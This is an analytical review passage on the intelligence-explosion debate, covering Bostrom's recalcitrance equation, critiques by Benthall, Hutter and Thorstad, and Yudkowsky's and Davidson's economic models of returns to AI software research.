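The same comparison appears as an equation in Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence. Bostrom's model is

dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, dI/dt is its rate of growth, O is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If a system works on itself, O rises with I. With constant recalcitrance and O proportional to I, growth is exponential.

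Benthall asks what happens if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the system finds the easy improvements before the hard ones. Suppose a system at level 100 gains 20 points per year. At level 200 it puts in twice the effort, but each point is twice as hard to gain, so it still gains 20 points per year. Growth is then linear, so Benthall concludes there is no explosion.

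But recalcitrance need not rise linearly with intelligence. If optimization power O is proportional to intelligence I, and recalcitrance R is proportional to I^q, where q sets how quickly improvement gets harder, then dI/dt is proportional to I^(1−q). Growth is exponential when q is 0 and linear when q is 1. Between those values it is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If q is negative, so that improvement gets easier as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic. Benthall acknowledges that the argument is not decisive and uses it to show that recalcitrance matters.

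To find out how recalcitrant intelligence is, he examines prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence. He models a predictor that starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for different hypotheses, and updates it on data by Bayes' rule. Such a predictor could improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy:** it could calculate the update more exactly, but no better than perfectly.
- **Speed:** it could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
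- **Prior:** it could start with better probabilities, but Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- **Data:** it could collect more informative data, but for this it has to interact with the world.

He concludes that changes to algorithms alone cannot take a system far, and that further improvement would mainly require faster hardware and better data. The limits he identifies are real, but he does not estimate how far existing systems are from them. A system that approximates Bayes' rule slowly and roughly might improve enormously before it came close to applying the rule perfectly. His treatment of the prior also depends on how research is classified. When researchers test several designs and keep the one that learns best, they are in effect using data to choose a better prior, and most people would call the result a better algorithm.

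Hutter reached a similar conclusion about fixed hardware, although he agreed with most of Chalmers's analysis and Chalmers counted him among the four wholehearted supporters of a singularity. Hutter imagines a society of software agents in a virtual world. If its computing resources are fixed, he considers an intelligence explosion implausible "even with algorithmic improvements". If the society gets more computing power but uses it only to add agents, each agent's intelligence remains bounded. The society might invent things faster and even count as more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to get more intelligent as more individuals take part in them.

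He gives little argument for the claim about fixed resources, and Benthall's argument does not establish how large the gains could be. Bostrom's equation could help settle that question if someone measured its terms, but Benthall points out that Bostrom supplied no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Without units, nobody could estimate how quickly improvement gets harder.

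## Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published online in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, is the fullest academic attack on the proportionality premise. It gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would grow as fast, and for as long, as an explosion requires, and argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have done too little to answer them. Earlier critics suggested that gains in machine intelligence might shrink but offered few measurements, whereas Thorstad draws his evidence from the history of research and computing.

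### The claim he targets

Thorstad defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will cause a fundamental break in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the intelligence of self-improving AI, and the break comes when that intelligence exceeds the average human's by several orders of magnitude.

For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts two claims that most of the 2012 sceptics denied: that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow, and above all the assumption that it will last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population in 2026. The United Nations now expects population to level off at around 11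 billion by 2100. A period of accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration will continue through several orders of magnitude.

Thorstad also considers exponential growth often too slow to count as an explosion, and says most authors have hyperbolic growth in mind. At 2 percent growth per year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years, but with a doubling every two years it takes only twenty. Chalmers required only that superintelligence follow within decades, and a thousandfold increase in twenty years would meet that standard. An argument that works only against hyperbolic growth would therefore not refute much of Chalmers's conclusion.

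### The burden of proof

One of the five reasons is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a thousand. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises that probability only to about 1 percent. So showing that explosive growth is physically possible, or offering a few suggestive considerations, is not enough.

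The principle is sound, but how much it achieves depends on the prior, and Thorstad does not give a number. One of his five reasons for a low prior is that long runs of accelerating growth are rare. The other four largely explain why they are rare, so a reader who lowers the prior for that rarity and again for each explanation counts some of the evidence twice.

Chalmers asked proponents of the intelligence explosion to argue that nothing would stop it, and opponents to say which obstacle would. Thorstad does what Chalmers asked of opponents. In the 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis. The published paper calls them "undersupported" and recommends low credence. This claim is significantly weaker, because an undersupported assumption may still be true.

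### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, but the remaining ones are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. He cites drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites farming, where rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent.

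His main example is the computer chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. If productivity halves, it takes twice as many researchers to keep growth at the same rate. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of the study, gives the decline in research productivity as about 6.8 percent per year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

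Thorstad allows that AI researchers might avoid one cause of this pattern, which is that human researchers struggle to master an ever larger stock of knowledge. But he argues that the underlying difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder. The effect may be mild over a few cycles of self-improvement, but it compounds over many.

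This is good evidence that a fixed research effort produces less and less progress. It does not establish that progress slows, and progress in chips did not slow. Bloom and colleagues attribute exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset the falling productivity. An intelligence explosion would also involve rising effort, since each improved system would do more of the research. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that diminishing research productivity is not a claim about how much research AI systems could supply. He also notes that some arguments for the hypothesis, such as growth models by Tom Davidson and David Roodman, already include falling research productivity. Those models produce explosive growth when effort rises quickly enough to outweigh it.

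Chalmers's proportionality premise sets no time limit, so diminishing growth bears on it less directly than Thorstad suggests. Thorstad takes diminishing growth to mean that more intelligent systems will eventually bring less than proportionate increases in design ability. Suppose human designers need one year to make a system 10 percent better than themselves, and that system needs three years to make one 10 percent better than itself. Ideas have become harder to find, yet the premise still holds. It fails only if the harder problems reduce what a designer can achieve however long it works, or if each generation has a deadline.

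### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad expects bottlenecks, single obstacles that hold back a whole process, throughout AI development. He takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If one hour of a ten-hour program goes to a step that nobody can speed up, improving the other steps cannot make the program more than ten times faster. Computer scientists have long worked on search algorithms and neural networks, and if these are already near their best possible performance, little room for improvement remains. Better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and power plants, and he does not find it plausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

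Thorstad writes in one passage that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and in another that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports only the first claim. A tenfold increase in the speed of research would still be an enormous change. The limit also applies only to a fixed procedure, and a better designer may find one that avoids the slow step. How much a bottleneck matters therefore depends on how well other inputs can substitute for the scarce one, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Thorstad's point about software is conditional because he gives no estimate of how close existing algorithms are to the best possible ones.

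Thorstad's fourth reason concerns physical limits, and he again uses chips as his example. Packing more transistors into the same area increases the energy flowing through it, which raises the risk of overheating. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and at that scale quantum effects begin to interfere. He concludes that any path to better AI will eventually meet constraints that are hard to get around.

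Few defenders of an explosion would deny this, because "eventually" leaves open how far AI could go first. Chalmers counted resource shortages among his defeaters and accepted that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something, such as energy. But he thought foreseeable supplies would last for many generations of AI+, though he gave no calculation for this either. The chip evidence is also much more relevant to hardware than to software, since people can improve an algorithm without making transistors smaller.

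### Computing power and performance

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of five tasks: computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each, the computing power used rose exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which many readers will find hard to believe.

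Some of this depends on the choice of scale. The chess and Go results are Elo ratings, so their linear rise is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and says that nobody has provided plausible ones. Winning odds show such growth for the games. It is less clear whether they are a plausible measure of intelligence, but the same is true of Elo ratings.

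He also infers too much from the pattern when he writes that if intelligence grows less than linearly with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing power. This is true if the relation is logarithmic, but not for every relation that is less than linear. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points to a score that starts at 100. Doubling the score then takes 10 billion times the computing power, and doubling it again takes a further 100 billion billion times. If the score instead rises with the cube root of computing power, every eightfold increase in computing power doubles the score. Exponential growth in computing power then gives exponential growth in the score, at a third of the rate.

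The cube root is an example of a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. In a footnote, Thorstad discusses scaling laws, which are power laws that relate a deep-learning model's error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. He says that on the leading estimates these laws fall short of the proportionality Chalmers needs. That may be true, but a model's error is not a measure of its intelligence or of its ability to design a successor, so the comparison needs an assumption about how to convert error into either.

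This last reason is strongest against people who predict an explosion by extending hardware trends. Chalmers's premise is about how a designer's intelligence affects the intelligence of the systems it designs, and his argument does not assume that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. The evidence from chess, Go and weather prediction is about how hardware affects performance, so it would count directly against the premise only if designers improved their successors mainly by giving them more hardware.

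### The Turing example

Thorstad calls Chalmers's support for the premise the "observational argument". He regards Chalmers's prediction that small gains would lead to breakthroughs as a restatement of the premise. It adds slightly to the premise, since it suggests a mechanism and predicts increasing returns, but Chalmers gives no evidence for it. The argument therefore depends on the comparison between Alan Turing and an average person.

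He first objects that the example covers only one moment, while the premise is about a long process. Turing's work came at the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries or met serious bottlenecks. Even if returns were high then, they may have fallen since or may fall later.

Thorstad mostly passes over Chalmers's qualifications. When Thorstad quotes the premise, he omits the words "or increases of a certain sort", with which Chalmers allowed that only some increases in intelligence might count. He also doesn't discuss Chalmers's weaker versions, which limit the premise to certain systems or to about 100 generations. These versions avoid the objection that nothing grows forever, but the Turing example still gives them little support, because one observation is not much better evidence for 100 generations than for an infinite number.

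It is also hard to infer any proportion from the example. Comparing two designers provides the right kind of evidence for the premise, but Chalmers does not say how much more capable Turing was, or how much better a computer is than "nothing of importance".

Thorstad's other objection is that the example conflates intelligence with design capacity. The premise is that more intelligent systems are better designers, but the example compares people who differ in design capacity. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer.

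Thorstad is right that the sentence about Turing refers to "design capacities", and Chalmers himself had warned that intelligence might be a poor guide to them. Thorstad's own comparison is weaker. He names no one more intelligent than Turing, and a person who never designed a computer may have had the ability but lacked the training, opportunity or interest. Chalmers's premise is about what a designer can create, whether or not the designer creates it.

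Chalmers could reply by replacing intelligence with design capacity throughout, as his version of the argument without intelligence allows. Thorstad anticipates this and answers that the Turing example then fails for two reasons. It is not obvious that the machines Turing designed had any design capacity of their own, so they do not show that a better designer creates better designers. It is also not obvious that the gap in design capacity between Turing and an average person was small, as Chalmers needs it to be. People who judge the gap by what Turing designed should call it large.

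This answer succeeds, but it also weakens Chalmers's case. If observers measure a designer's capacity only by the designer's products, capacity and products match by definition, so the match is no evidence for the premise. The Turing example therefore gives the premise almost no support. The premise could still be true, and Thorstad's evidence against it has to come from his arguments about growth.

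### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. His best-known illustration begins with a project in which outside contributors supply constant effort, c, and the system's intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months. Constant effort yields exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so Bostrom assumes that it does.

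He then supposes that the system starts to work on itself, and that its effort equals its intelligence. At the "crossover", the system contributes as much as everyone else, so I equals c. From then on

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

and the time until the system reaches m times its level at the crossover is 18 × log₂(2m/(m + 1)) months. For a doubling, m is 2 and the answer is 7.5 months. As m goes to infinity, the fraction approaches 2, its logarithm approaches 1, and the time approaches 18 months. Growth without bound in a year and a half follows directly from the assumptions.

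The result depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance. The cases in the table have the same growth rate at the crossover and differ only in how recalcitrance varies with intelligence.

| Increase since the crossover | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I | Recalcitrance is constant | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 16 years |
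| 100 times | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 months | 13.5 years | about 2,150 years |

In all three columns, a system that is twice as intelligent puts in twice as much effort. This assumption resembles the proportionality premise, but Thorstad finds it more plausible at first sight because it doesn't require recalcitrance to stay constant. The table shows that the assumption is compatible with both an explosion in 18 months and a wait of two millennia, so anyone who argues for an explosion has to show separately that improvement stays easy.

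Bostrom offers several reasons to expect this, and Thorstad finds all of them weak. Three describe improvements that might well happen:

- **Brain emulation:** once engineers can copy a human brain in software, they may quickly find ways to simplify and improve the copy. Thorstad agrees, but points out that Bostrom himself expects the easy improvements to run out.
- **Content:** a system that reads quickly could absorb the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has that knowledge, and that it has taken people only so far.
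- **Hardware:** a project could buy more or faster computers. Thorstad replies that decades of rapid hardware growth have not brought comparable gains in intelligence.

Bostrom also suggests that programmers might be one insight away from a great leap, or that a system's general reasoning might overtake its specialised methods and then improve rapidly. Thorstad considers both possible, but says they only restate the hope behind the hypothesis unless there is evidence that they are likely.

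Members of an online reading group had made related criticisms in *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of the same chapter. One commenter asked why a human-level AI that could read very quickly would not already have read most of the internet on its way to that level. This objection is strong now that developers train large language models on huge amounts of internet text from the start. Similarly, developers will probably have already used any spare hardware that is cheap and useful. Another participant defended Bostrom by suggesting that an AI might be unable to use such resources until it crossed some threshold, but conceded that the threshold would then need explaining. The discussion also noted that these are one-off gains, which would not keep recalcitrance low over many generations.

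Thorstad's most specific criticism concerns the 18-month doubling. Bostrom says this roughly matches Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip capacity about every two years, combined with advances in software. Thorstad replies that intelligence did not double along with chip capacity, and that the effort behind chips rose eighteenfold instead of staying constant. He concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing for hardware gains and even more for intelligence gains, which on Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth.

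Thorstad is right that effort was not constant, but his conclusion about hardware does not follow. He and Bostrom both define recalcitrance as the effort per unit of gain, not the effort per doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled every two years, so density and the number of units gained per year both grew by a factor of about three million. Research effort rose by a factor of 18. The effort per unit therefore fell by a factor of more than 150,000 rather than rising, though it fell somewhat more slowly than Bostrom assumed.

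The result reverses if intelligence rises by a fixed number of points each time chip capacity doubles. Points then accumulate at a constant rate while research effort rises eighteenfold, so effort per point also rises eighteenfold. Thorstad's conclusion that Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth therefore depends on his claim about computing power and performance, and the evidence from chip research alone cannot establish it. Bostrom's argument needs intelligence to double along with the hardware, but he gives little reason to think that it does.

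### What he concedes

Thorstad denies that the proportionality premise will keep holding through a long process of self-improvement, but he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He writes that sceptics need not deny that the premise held at some points in the history of AI, and he accepts that research at an early stage often has constant or increasing returns. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. If AI research is still at an early stage when machines take it over, the premise could hold for a while on his account, and he does not say how to recognise the end of that stage. He also sets aside weaker economic claims about AI and growth, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

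Thorstad stood by the paper in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He said he chose the singularity hypothesis because Chalmers and Bostrom had defended it in enough detail to merit an academic reply, although he thought it was already losing popularity when he began. He called a "weak" version, without the accelerating growth and the vast superiority over humans, an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion.

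Thorstad was reluctant to forecast AI progress himself, and said that sceptics had also embarrassed themselves by saying AI would never do something that it did six months later. He also told Into AI Safety that there were "counter models" to his argument, and mentioned work by the research group Epoch AI and by people at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He did not say where he thought those models went wrong.

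## How the premise became a parameter

Models of the kind Thorstad mentioned go back to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky started from Chalmers's premise and asked how large the returns are when an AI uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. He had no measurements that could settle this. Over the next twelve years, economic models of research narrowed the question to a number that people could try to estimate, the returns to software research (r).

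### Returns on reinvested cognition

An AI can use its cognitive labour to obtain more computing power, build faster computers or find better algorithms. Each of these gives it more cognitive labour to use in the same way. Yudkowsky illustrates the process with a nuclear reactor, where a neutron that splits an atom releases further neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in the current one. The reaction dies away if this factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

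In the first human-made reactor, at the University of Chicago in 1942, the factor reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the operators shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Counting only the immediate neutrons, the factor was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the factor had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

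So the same multiplication can be slow or very fast, depending on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky applies this to AI by distinguishing improvements that need new chip factories, which take years, from software changes or purchases of existing computing power, which can take effect almost at once. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can keep improving by the quick routes alone.

Yudkowsky then sets out three positions on the returns. In an "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more work yields only linear gains, so reinvestment soon adds almost nothing. For example, if the extra capacity for work equals the base-10 logarithm of the work put in, an AI that puts in 1,000 units gets back 3, and reinvesting those 3 raises the return only to 3.0013. In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its output and grows exponentially, and the growth rate rises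 gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are far higher because an AI can improve its own hardware and algorithms, whereas people have never been able to enlarge or speed up their brains.

Yudkowsky's main tool for choosing between these positions is "folding in", which means taking the difficulty of a problem as past researchers found it and asking what would happen if the researchers improved along with the product. Computer chips got faster while the brains of their designers did not. If the designers had run on the chips, they would have sped up too. Yudkowsky argues that if chips had become harder to improve fast enough to prevent acceleration even in that case, human engineers would have made slower progress than they did. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to suppose that chips become much harder to improve just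 as AI starts designing them, which would be an odd coincidence.

Intel's investment in chips also grew, but Yudkowsky notes that the chips improved faster. Folding in, where a technology's own output supplies the effort behind it, leads to acceleration only if the technology improves faster than that effort grows. The later models make this comparison explicit.

Yudkowsky concluded that returns were high, based largely on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he saw no sign of steeply diminishing returns. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and the fuller version still lacks numbers for how much selection pressure each step took and how much ability it added. He also grants that the difficulty curve is almost certainly different for evolution than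 for engineers. The fossil record may count against very poor returns, but it cannot show whether returns to AI research are above or below a particular threshold.

The method Yudkowsky proposed was more important for what followed. Each side should state its view as a curve relating cumulative investment to output, and say which historical observations would refute it. Someone could then put the curves in a common model and compare them. He expected such a model to give rough yes-or-no answers to a few questions rather than precise forecasts, and he left building it to others.

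### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson built a model for Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which he described as Yudkowsky's paper "but with quantitative predictions". He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

The central quantity is effective compute. For the largest training run at any time, it is the product of three factors:

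effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Computing power here means the number of arithmetic operations. Doubling the software level has the same effect as doubling the number of operations, because the algorithms then get twice as much out of each operation. The model measures better algorithms, better chips and bigger budgets on one scale, effective compute, which rises eightfold if all three factors double.

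It then links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's best guess, AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks requires the equivalent of 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms, and AI that can perform all of them requires 10³⁶. That is a gap of a factor of 10,000, though he considered factors as small as about 10 or as large as about 100 million plausible. This is the weakest step, since he had to infer the gap from loose evidence such as the relation between brain size and ability, or the improvement from one language model to the next.

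The full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020, so tasks that accounted for 2 percent of all pay make up 2 percent of the total. AI can automate a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to run as many copies as the work requires. Davidson uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks, whether as a single system or a collection of specialised ones.

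Even partial automation speeds up research. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, human researchers can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles the work they do there. If AI also doubles the work done on its half, total output doubles, and if AI does more than that, output rises further. But extra AI labour on the automated tasks cannot fully make up for a shortage of human labour on the rest. Under Davidson's best guess for how strongly the remaining tasks limit total output, automating half of the tasks raises output between twofold and eightfold, and automating three-quarters raises it between fourfold and about sixtyfold. The extra research improves software and chips, and the resulting increase in effective compute lets AI automate more tasks.

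*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, traces the model's link between computing power and ability to an earlier forecasting framework by Ajeya Cotra, and its treatment of automation to growth economics, including a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues.

Davidson fitted an economic model to historical data to estimate returns to research separately for hardware and software. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced roughly 5 doublings of computing power per dollar. For software, each doubling of cumulative spending produced roughly 1.25 doublings of the software level. The software figure, which is the same kind of quantity as r, is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of spending growth that he called shaky and on a deliberately cautious assumption that software for training AGI had doubled every 2.5 years. Most measurements in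 particular fields suggested one to two years. With the same spending figures, a doubling time of one year would have given returns of about 3.1.

In the best-guess case, the transition takes about 12 years if AI contributes nothing to research and about 5 years if it does. The median of 10,000 simulations with varying inputs was about 3 years. The returns to software affected the results less than how much computing power AGI requires, how wide the gap from 20 to 100 percent is, and how well research can proceed in parallel. Effective compute rises during the transition even if returns to software research are low, because investors are also spending more and engineers are making better chips.

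Returns to research become more important once AI can do all the research. Davidson thought it more likely than not that software progress would then accelerate until total AI cognitive output had risen by several orders of magnitude. This "software-only singularity", as he called it, was a side topic in a report about the years before full automation, and he modeled it in the same simulation as everything else. To find out whether the feedback loop could sustain itself, researchers had to separate it from the other sources of growth.

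### The toy model with fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts at the point where AI can do all AI research and holds the stock of hardware fixed from then on. Any acceleration in the model therefore has to come from software, so it doesn't depend on chip design and manufacturing, which sceptics often argue are too slow for an explosion.

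Their toy model of the loop starts with one AGI that writes one research paper a month. Papers stand for progress, and after enough of them, researchers find a way to run each AGI on half the computing power, so the same hardware can run twice as many. The number of AGIs grows, but the individual AGIs never get smarter or faster.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers. One AGI writes them in 2 months, after which there are two AGIs. In the fizzle, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, so the next takes 6, which two AGIs write in 3 months. The one after that takes 18, which four AGIs write in 4.5 months. In the explosion, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two AGIs write the next 3 papers in 1.5 months, and four AGIs write the 4.5 after that in a little over a month. The table continues both cases.

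| Doubling | AGIs at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Fizzle: complete at month | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken | Explosion: complete at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 26.4 | 10.1 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
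| 10 | 512 | 39,366 | 76.9 | 226.7 | 76.9 | 0.2 | 7.5 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so if the number of papers needed triples each time, each doubling takes 3/2 as long as the one before. If the number rises by half, each doubling takes 1.5/2, or three-quarters, as long. The times are then 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, which add up to 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Taken literally, the model reaches infinite efficiency at month 8. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress before that, but they don't know how far off those limits are.

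If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take 2 months and growth would be exponential, which is the boundary between the two cases.

### The growth law

The toy model advances in jumps. A continuous version comes from the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Growth in that model comes from research, but a steady rate of growth requires ever more research effort. Davidson had already used such models in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, to explain why income per person has grown at a merely constant rate for 80 years while the number of researchers has grown exponentially. Applied to AI software, the law is

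dA/dt = k · E^λ · A^(1−β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the software level, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time.
- E is research effort, the quality-weighted amount of work that people or AI systems do per unit of time.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) describes how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, it gives only about 1.4 times the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
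- β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a given effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If β is 1, it always brings the same absolute improvement, which is a shrinking percentage. If β is above 1, even the absolute improvement shrinks.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose the software level doubles. The last factor falls to 1/2^β of what it was, so to keep the growth rate steady, E^λ has to rise by a factor of 2^β. Effort itself then has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ), which means it has to double β/λ times. If one doubling of software requires β/λ doublings of effort, one doubling of effort supports λ/β doublings of software. When effort grows at a constant rate, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, and so

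r = λ/β

For example, if research effort doubles every two years and that is just enough for software to double every year, r is 2.

This calculation works whether people or AI do the research. If people do it, effort grows because companies hire more of them. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, effort depends on the software level. Eth and Davidson assume that effort is proportional to the software level, so doubling the level doubles the effort. Critics can dispute this assumption, since a better AI may be equivalent to more or less than a proportional increase in researchers.

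With λ equal to 1 and E proportional to A, the law becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(2−β)

where c is a new constant that includes k. The proportional growth rate is c · A^(1−β). It rises as software improves if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and falls if β is above 1. Since r is 1/β in this case, progress accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r is exactly 1, and fizzles if r is below 1. In the example of software that doubles every year while human effort doubles every two, effort would start to double every year as soon as AI took over. That is more than enough to keep up the old pace, so the pace increases.

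The duration of each doubling follows from the same equation. When A is twice as high, growth proceeds 2^(1−β) times as fast in proportional terms, so the next doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the last. In terms of r, the factor is

2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, and at r = 3 it takes about 37 percent less time. The toy model fits the same formula. If the number of papers needed rises by a factor m with each doubling, then r is log 2/log m, which is 0.63 in the fizzle case and 1.71 in the explosion case.

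The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | β (with λ = 1) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

At r = 0.5, growth is linear. Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as fast as intelligence rises corresponds to β = 0, where improvements never get harder in percentage terms and r is infinite.

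A fizzle can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes one month and r = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with recent yearly progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. On the same assumptions, software would improve only about fourfold in the second full year.

If λ is below 1, the threshold stays at r = 1, but growth speeds up or slows down more gradually because the factor becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). With λ = 0.5, each doubling at r = 3 takes 79 percent as long as the last, compared with 63 percent at λ = 1, and each doubling at r = 0.7 takes 16 percent longer, compared with 35 percent. Two forecasters who agree on r could therefore still disagree considerably about how quickly an explosion would accelerate.

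The evidence for the law is mostly indirect. In many industries, including shipbuilding and solar panels, costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Eth and Davidson regard this as a similar pattern, but it relates costs to production, while r relates software to research. They also cite the economy as a whole, where exponentially growing research has accompanied slower exponential growth in income. They call the form of the law one of the more likely places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis. The risk is greatest in the period that matters most, after AI has taken over the research, because nobody has observed how returns behave then.

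*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) keeps the semi-endogenous model as its basis but treats the initial speed-up, the diminishing returns to parallel labour and the distance to the limits of software as separate parameters alongside r. A high value of r is not enough on its own to establish that an explosion would be quick or go far.

### What has dropped out of the premise

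Because the growth law relates the software level to research effort, general intelligence no longer appears, and nobody has to decide whether one system is 10 percent more intelligent than another. Eth and Davidson choose the units of software so that running twice as many copies of the same AI counts as a doubling, as does any gain in ability that adds as much to AI's cognitive output. Once AI does all the research, they measure that output by its effect on further AI research, though they admit that the unit is "murky" before then.

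Chalmers had partly generalized the premise by stating it for an arbitrary capacity G, but G still belonged to an individual designer. In the toy model, the number of AGIs grows but none is ever a better researcher than the first, so the model describes what Ord calls an efficiency explosion. Yudkowsky had also argued that Good demanded too much of the first machine, because an AI that was very good at computer science could start the process without surpassing humans at everything. It could be poor at persuading people, for example.

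The growth law also drops the successive generations of AI in Chalmers's premise, and it includes calendar time, which the premise leaves out. Researchers who know r, λ and the current doubling time can calculate how long a hundredfold improvement would take, as long as r and λ stay constant and effort keeps pace with software.

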